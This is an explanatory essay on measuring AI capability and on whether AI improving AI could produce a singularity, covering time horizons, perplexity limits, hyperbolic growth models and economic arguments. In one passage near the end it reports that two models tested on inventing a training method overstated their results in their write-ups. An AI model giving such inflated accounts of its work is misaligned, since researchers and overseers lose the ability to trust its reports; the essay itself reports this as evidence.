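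The drawback of Epoch AI's index is that its points have no everyday meaning, unlike the hours of human work that METR uses to measure time horizons (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). In METR's formula, capability corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, so if capability rises by the same amount every year, the horizon grows exponentially. A straight line on Epoch AI's index and an exponential on METR's chart can therefore represent the same progress.

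The same proportional increase in the time horizon does not always represent the same gain in capability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's 228 tasks are for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

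This does not explain the recent speed-up, which happened mostly at horizons above 30 minutes. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the horizon rose from 3.5 to 60 minutes, doubling every 174 days. It then doubled every 113 days until Opus 4.5.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) extends the objection Felten faced over chess ratings to every measure of AI capability, arguing that none has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for heat. A measure can still be useful if it predicts something people care about, but the index has a weakness here. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

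### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved mathematics problems avoid some of the weaknesses of benchmarks, because mathematicians chose them for their own reasons and nobody can train a model on the answers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

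Fewer than 32 were resolved in those 34 years, an average of less than one a year. The recent pace of 64 a year is about seventy times as high. Djbinder also found no sign that AI succeeds mainly by finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

If many famous problems are of similar difficulty, a model that improves steadily will solve almost none of them for years and then many at once, so the jump does not show that mathematical ability grew seventyfold. The count can also rise by only 68 more, the number of problems left on the list, and at the recent pace models would solve those in about a year. Mathematics is another field that suits reinforcement learning, because a computer can often check a proof.

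### The exchange over perplexity

The choice of measure became a policy question on November 30, 2026, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring the gap by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026).

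Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is $e^L$, where $L$ is the average loss that scaling laws describe. A perplexity of 7 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Researchers can measure it for any model without human timings or graders.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

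Kaplan's objections are strong. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay under the limit while its models became far more capable. Perplexity also makes progress look slow, even while AI's time horizon keeps doubling. According to the formula from Hoffmann's team, a thousand times Chinchilla's training compute lowers perplexity only from 6.9 to 5.9, and no amount of compute can bring it below 5.4.

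### What the time horizon implies about a singularity

To get a date from the time horizon, a forecaster has to choose a threshold. A working year of 2,000 hours is 5.6 doublings beyond a working week. AI would reach that threshold in August 2028 if the time horizon doubles every 110 days, or in late 2029 if it doubles every 196 days. Nobody has shown that a year is the right threshold, or that AI which passes it on METR's tasks could do a year of ordinary work.

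The horizon might also rise sharply without a comparable increase in ability. Cotra points out that people usually split a project of several months into parts and give them to different workers. If AI agents can do the same, they might make steady progress on projects of almost any size once they can handle tasks of about 80 hours. She doubts that this will fully work, because splitting up a six-month project well might take two months.

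By METR's definition, an AI has an infinite time horizon if it succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length. A competent professional may also meet that standard, so an infinite horizon would not mean infinite intelligence. If the horizon followed a hyperbola to infinity in 2028, AI would have matched people on this kind of task, and the measure would no longer be useful.

Researchers also cannot detect the feedback loop of an intelligence explosion from the horizon alone. A steady doubling time could mean that AI contributes little to research, or that it contributes a great deal while further improvements become harder to find.

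## Can exponential growth lead to a singularity?

Steady exponential growth cannot lead to a singularity. The growing quantity is finite at every date, and, as Kurzweil conceded in 2006, exponential growth looks the same at every point. A quantity becomes infinite at a definite date only if its growth rate rises fast enough as it grows. AI systems that improve AI systems might produce such growth, depending on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Current estimates are too uncertain to show whether they would.

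### How feedback produces a date

Suppose a quantity $x$ grows according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a\,x^{1+\varepsilon}$$

where $a$ is a constant. The growth rate is then $a x^{\varepsilon}$. If $\varepsilon = 0$, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If $\varepsilon$ is above zero, the rate rises as $x$ grows. Dividing both sides by $x^{1+\varepsilon}$ and integrating from a starting value $x_0$ gives

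$$x_0^{-\varepsilon} - x^{-\varepsilon} = a\varepsilon t \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{x_0}{\left(1 - a\varepsilon x_0^{\varepsilon}\, t\right)^{1/\varepsilon}}$$

The denominator reaches zero, and $x$ becomes infinite, at

$$t^* = \frac{1}{a\,\varepsilon\,x_0^{\varepsilon}} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon\, g_0}$$

where $g_0 = a x_0^{\varepsilon}$ is the growth rate at the start.

For example, suppose computing power starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate that would double it every two years, so $g_0 = 0.347$ per year. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, computing power becomes infinite after $1/(0.1 \times 0.347) = 28.9$ years.

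| Years from the start | Exponential ($\varepsilon = 0$) | With feedback ($\varepsilon = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 71 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 135,000 |
| 25 | 5,800 | 550 million |
| 28 | 16,000 | $2 \times 10^{15}$ |
| 28.9 | 22,000 | infinite |

Halving $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 doubles the wait to 58 years, and at 0.01 it is almost 300 years. A forecaster therefore has to know $\varepsilon$ accurately, which is difficult because at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each doubling takes only 7 percent less time than the one before, a difference that is easy to miss in noisy data.

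Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* argues that positive feedback loops produce exponential growth, never singularities, and that even an Earth made of solid uranium-235 would explode exponentially. This is true of a chain reaction, in which each neutron releases about the same number of new ones in the same time. But a better chip designer might improve the next design and also finish it sooner, which would make $\varepsilon$ greater than zero.

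### Machines that design faster machines

Yudkowsky made an early version of this argument, which the economist Robin Hanson called the closest thing he had seen to a coherent case for explosive economic growth. As Hanson (1998) quoted it in *Singularity*, computer performance doubles every couple of years while human minds of constant ability do the work. Yudkowsky expected computers to match people around 2035 at that pace. If computers then took over the work, the next doubling would take two years, the one after that one year, then six months, and so on, for a total of four years (2 + 1 + ½ + …).

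Moravec's version has people and computers working together. Let $V$ be computing power, measured so that $V = 1$ contributes as much to research as all human researchers do. Knowledge $X$ grows through both contributions, and each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power by the same factor:

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = 1 + V, \qquad V = e^{X} \quad\Rightarrow\quad V = \frac{1}{e^{-t} - 1}$$

The curve becomes infinite at $t = 0$. If computing power doubles every two years while people do nearly all the research, one unit of $t$ is 2.9 years. The curve is less than 1 percent above an ordinary exponential fourteen years before $t = 0$, about 60 percent above it three years before, and about ten times as high three and a half months before. Computers contribute as much to the research as people do only two years before $t = 0$.

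If Moravec is right about the mechanism, decades of ordinary exponential growth are not evidence for or against a coming singularity, because the curve over those decades would look the same with or without feedback.

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff had published a model in 1985 that also includes money. In Sandberg's summary, $C$ is the effective size of the computer science community, counting people and AI, and $x$ is computing power per dollar. Spending on AI adds to the community, and a larger community improves computers faster:

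$$\frac{dC}{dt} = R\,x, \qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = A\,C \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{dC}{dt} = R + \frac{A}{2}\left(C^2 - 1\right)$$

Both $C$ and $x$ start at 1, when machines reach nearly human ability. The $C^2$ term makes growth hyperbolic. Sandberg assumed that computing power per dollar initially doubles every four years and calculated when the model reaches infinity for three levels of spending. At $R = 1$, each year's spending initially buys AI equal to the whole human community.

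| Spending $R$ | Years until infinity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 |

Solving the equation exactly gives slightly shorter times of 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years. Cutting the budget by 99 percent delays the singularity by only 17 years, because improvements in computing soon matter more than the budget. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, as Kurzweil predicts, the model puts the singularity between 2033 and 2050.

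All three models assume that doubling computing power takes a fixed amount of research, however many doublings have come before.

### Chalmers and Thorstad

The philosopher David Chalmers generalized the argument in 2010. He distinguished Good's intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which faster hardware makes the designers think faster. The intelligence explosion depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

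Suppose each generation of AI is 10 percent better than the last at designing its successor. After fifty generations, AI is about 117 times as good at this as it was at the start. If each generation also works 10 percent faster than the last and the first takes a year, infinitely many generations fit into eleven years. But if the gains in ability shrink from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, ability levels off about 21 percent above its starting point. Whether this process leads to a singularity therefore depends almost entirely on whether the gains stay the same size.

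The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim that needs much stronger evidence than its defenders have given. He wrote that good ideas become harder to find, and that one slow step can hold up a whole process however fast the others become. He added that computing needs physical resources, and that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the hardware behind it.

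Hanson had made a similar point about slow steps in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. A tractor has thousands of parts, and even a spectacular improvement in one usually makes the tractor only slightly better.

Chalmers considered diminishing returns but thought that gains might grow instead. He argued that Alan Turing was not vastly more capable than an average person, yet Turing helped design the computer while the average person designs nothing of importance. This is good evidence that small differences in ability can matter a great deal at a particular time. But Turing worked before anyone had thought of the basic ideas, so the example doesn't show that returns stay high after researchers have found the easy improvements.

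The resource limits Thorstad describes rule out infinite growth but not a very large increase. He also argues that good ideas become harder to find and that the slowest steps limit overall progress. These two problems could prevent the acceleration from starting at all, and researchers can partly test for them with data.

### Hyperbolic growth in history

Human population is the best-known case of hyperbolic growth. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms) reports that von Foerster's team fitted the equation above to 24 estimates of world population from the year 0 to 1958 and found an $\varepsilon$ of about 1. The team predicted that population would become infinite on November 13, 2026, but the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. The biologist Joel Cohen pointed out that the estimate had an error of five and a half years either way (Gibbs,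 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*).

The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for such growth in 1993. More people have more ideas, so technology improves at a rate proportional to population. For most of history, better technology fed more people instead of making each person richer, so population grew in step with technology. The growth rate of population $L$ is then proportional to $L$, so $dL/dt$ is proportional to $L^2$.

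Accounts differ on when population stopped following the curve. Sandberg gives 1970, a historian whom Gibbs interviewed gives around 1993, and *End of the world in 2026?* gives around 2000. Von Foerster's formula, $179/(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}$ billion people, explains most of the disagreement.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion |
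| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |

The population growth rate stopped rising around 1970, but the population was already larger than the formula predicted and remained so until the mid-1990s. For more than twenty years, a forecaster who checked only the total population would have thought the formula was working well.

The date was also less certain than the error band suggests. *End of the world in 2026?* reports that a curve with a slightly different exponent, which reaches infinity around 2100, also fits reasonably well.

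The model failed because people chose to have fewer children, which broke the link between a richer world and a larger population. Rocha (2026), who had discussed von Foerster's paper with him, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that von Foerster expected some limit to act as a "people-stat" and wanted to warn against extrapolation. In the AI version of the feedback, the corresponding link is that better AI leads companies to run more of it, which they will do only as long as it is profitable and governments allow it.

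According to Sandberg, Hanson found that a few eras of exponential growth fitted estimates of world economic output over two million years better than a single hyperbola did. Output doubled every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. The eras lasted roughly equal numbers of doublings, so Hanson thought another jump in the growth rate might come this century.

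Foresight Institute quotes Robin Hanson's forecast that the world economy, which now doubles in about 15 years, would double every one to four weeks or so after the next transition. He assumed that growth would speed up 60- to 250-fold, as it did in the two earlier transitions. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. His shorter times follow only from a current doubling time of 6.3 years.

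If every era lasts the same number of doublings and every jump in the growth rate is the same size, the eras shorten so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite time. To avoid this, the essay assumes that each jump is a quarter the size of the last. It predicts that the next jump will be 15-fold and bring a doubling every year, probably starting between the 2020s and the 2040s. Two past jumps are too few to show which pattern is right.

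In 2020, the economist David Roodman added random shocks to the equation for hyperbolic growth and fitted it to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. His median date for infinite output was 2047. He did not take the infinity literally, and he found that recent growth had been slower than the model predicted. This slowdown in both output and population growth since about 1970 is the main historical evidence against an approaching singularity. However, the long-run data show that growth rates have risen enormously before, so present rates need not be permanent.

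### Infinity in a finite world

Real growth must leave a hyperbolic curve before the blow-up date, and how long before depends on how much room there is.

In the example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, computing power grows a thousandfold in 14 years, half the time it takes to become infinite. An ordinary exponential with the same start takes 20 years. If physical limits allowed only a thousandfold increase, computing power would reach that limit six years sooner with the feedback, and the date at which the formula becomes infinite would have no practical meaning. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the same increase takes less than three years. Strong feedback can therefore cause very abrupt change even though nothing becomes infinite.

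How the growth ends depends on which limit comes first. Sandberg describes a model by the political scientist Rein Taagepera in which population grows hyperbolically. If resources run out early, population levels off and probably declines. If people develop the technology to recycle resources in time, rapid growth continues until another limit applies. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect frictions to turn hyperbolic growth into an S-curve well before it reaches infinity, but they don't know where those frictions would begin for AI research. One approximate limit on hardware is that the energy efficiency of ordinary silicon can improve only a few hundredfold.

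### Does research on chips pay for itself?

Research has become harder. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

Thorstad cites this result as evidence against an intelligence explosion. But the 18-fold increase in researchers took more than forty years and about 21 doublings of the transistor count, so each doubling needed only 14 percent more researchers than the last. The number of human researchers could not have grown faster without far more spending. AI might allow faster growth, because a chip twice as fast can run twice as many AI researchers for the same money.

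Suppose AI does all the chip research, the number of AI researchers doubles whenever chips become twice as good, and the first doubling in chip performance takes two years. The next doubling needs 14 percent more work but has twice as many researchers, so it takes 0.57 times as long. If this pattern continues, the doublings take 2 years, 1.1 years, 0.65 years and so on, and infinitely many of them take less than five years in total. If the researchers partly duplicate one another's work, so that twice as many make progress only 41 percent faster, the total is about ten years.

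The 18-fold figure is therefore compatible with an explosion, even a rapid one, but the calculation leaves out most of what makes chips slow to improve. Companies have to build factories, order machines and test each process on real silicon. TSMC needs about three years for a new generation, and much of that time goes to work other than thinking. Chips already in use also don't get faster when someone designs a better one.

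For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and his co-authors found much lower returns. Research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had roughly halved. A feedback that could speed up computing might therefore be too weak to speed up the rest of the economy.

### Two conditions for a software explosion

AI developers can improve software without waiting for factories, so most recent work considers a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating even if the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) tests whether recent progress has been fast enough for one.

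His model has two conditions, and neither can make up for the other:

- Efficiency: AI must do more research with the same computing power, and this must improve faster than research becomes harder. Otherwise the number of automated researchers grows too slowly.
- Capability: AI must keep taking over tasks that only people can do. Otherwise the remaining human tasks hold up the rest, however cheap the automated ones become.

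Let $g_\nu$ be the yearly growth of efficiency, $g_\alpha$ the rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks, and $g_R$ the growth of research effort, all in logarithmic units. The number $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on one task can replace work on another. The conditions are

$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R} > 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_C = \frac{g_\alpha}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R} > 1$$

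Each ratio is a return on research. If $r_E$ is 2, for example, doubling the cumulative research effort doubles efficiency twice.

Tadepalli based $g_\alpha$ on METR's time horizons. From the distribution of task lengths, he estimated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. He attributed 46 percent of the growth in horizons to better software. For $g_R$, he used the growth in the staff of AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year. He then randomly sampled all the uncertain quantities 200,000 times.

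| | Main estimate | 95 percent interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns $r_E$ | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns $r_C$ | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The 49 percent is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and he stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion. The finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint is more robust, since the return to efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of the draws.

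A return slightly above 1 would hardly feel like an explosion. Suppose AI does all the research, capability is no obstacle, and doubling the research effort doubles the pace. The exponent in the growth equation is then $\varepsilon = 1 - 1/r_E$. Starting from Tadepalli's estimate that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, the formula gives these times:

| Efficiency returns | Thousandfold gain in efficiency | Infinity |
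|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4,000 years | never |
| 0.8 | 20 years | never |
| 1 | 7.5 years | never |
| 1.07 | 6 years | 17 years |
| 1.5 | 2.9 years | 3.3 years |
| 2.52 | 1.8 years | 1.8 years |

Plausible returns range from near-stagnation to a thousandfold gain in less than two years. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) describes the popular version of an intelligence explosion, in which AI becomes godlike almost instantly after crossing a threshold. That would need returns well above the main estimate and enough possible improvements to sustain the process.

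Much of the uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency progress. Estimates in Tadepalli's sources range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year, and an explosion is impossible in his model at the low end. Genewein and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain in the efficiency of running models, which would put the returns at about 1.3.

The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, as Tadepalli acknowledges. If past progress depended equally on staff and experiments, and computing for experiments grew fourfold a year, as it did for the largest training runs, then research effort would have grown about threefold a year. The efficiency returns would then drop to about 0.8, below the threshold.

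Two omissions instead bias the model toward slower progress. The model counts AI with much better judgment than any person about which research to pursue only as a gain in efficiency. In the model, AI also never takes over the last human tasks, although some experts expect AI research to be almost fully automated within a few years.

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a training method, which gives direct evidence on one of the tasks that still needs people. The two models that had not seen the human method achieved only 15 and 2 percent of its gain, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of the ability to invent.

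A single task can't rule out an explosion, since AI might speed up research greatly by doing everything else. But if people still have to supply the new ideas, the capability condition could be harder to meet than METR's trend suggests. Most of METR's data comes from tasks that a program can score, and AI may take over such tasks first.

### Would the economy accelerate too?

An explosion in AI research would not automatically produce explosive economic growth. Nordhaus argued in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) that this depends on whether information can replace ordinary goods, labor and capital, or only complement them. If it can replace them, cheap computing makes up a growing share of the economy and raises growth everywhere. Otherwise, the parts of the economy that computing doesn't improve hold growth back.

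He therefore checked several trends that should appear before a singularity. Productivity growth should speed up, and both the share of income going to the owners of capital and the share of computers and software in the capital stock should rise. Most of his tests, including the one for productivity, were negative. The two shares had risen, but so slowly that a singularity would be many decades away. His data predate the AI boom, so the results cannot rule out a later change.

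The Australian economist John Quiggin had reached a similar conclusion from the demand for computing. Writing as John Q (2005), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, he asked how much more computing people buy when it gets cheaper. If the price is $p$ and the elasticity of demand is $\eta$, the quantity bought is proportional to $p^{-\eta}$, so

$$\text{spending on computing} \propto p^{\,1-\eta}$$

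With an elasticity below 1, spending on computing falls as it gets cheaper. Computers become almost free and hardly affect growth any more. With an elasticity above 1, computing takes a growing share of the economy, and economic growth moves toward the pace of Moore's law. Growth stays near its usual 3 percent only if the elasticity is very close to 1, which he called a knife-edge.

If the price of computing halves every 1.7 years, spending on computing doubles every 8.5 years when the price elasticity of demand is 1.2 and halves every 8.5 years when it is 0.8. Quiggin thought in 2005 that the elasticity had been slightly above 1.

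He also suspected that diminishing returns might keep it there, as in weather forecasting, where steady improvements take exponentially more computing, but he had not worked out why. A simple model supports him. If the benefit of computing is $k \ln q$, where $q$ is the quantity bought, an extra unit is worth $k/q$. People buy until this equals the price $p$, so $pq = k$. Spending is therefore the same at any price, which means the elasticity is exactly 1. If AI followed this pattern, better chips would keep improving it without accelerating the economy.

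During the AI boom, spending on AI chips rose about 15-fold from early 2023 to the end of 2025, while computing per dollar roughly tripled. If cheaper computing were the only cause, the price elasticity of demand for computing would be about 3.5. But much better models also arrived in those years, and companies bought the chips in the hope of later revenue.

In October, Quiggin (2026) republished his old analysis as still relevant in *The Singularity has been postponed* and put superhuman AI twenty years away, "like fusion power". In November, in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) asked whether demand for AI would grow fast enough to produce the revenue that data center companies expect. He thought it somewhat more likely that AI would transform some fields, such as programming and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected, in which case most of the money invested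 in data centers would be lost. But if AI could do most kinds of work, he accepted that it would grow fast enough to take over the economy.

Hanson's economic models show that exponential growth could lead to a singularity without an intelligence explosion. Sandberg describes one in which machines replace human labor instead of complementing it. The economy then grows at least ten times as fast as now and doubles within months, because factories can make more workers whenever there is work for them. Technology improves no faster than before, so the result does not depend on high returns to research, but it does require machines that can replace people in nearly all work and enough energy and materials to build them.
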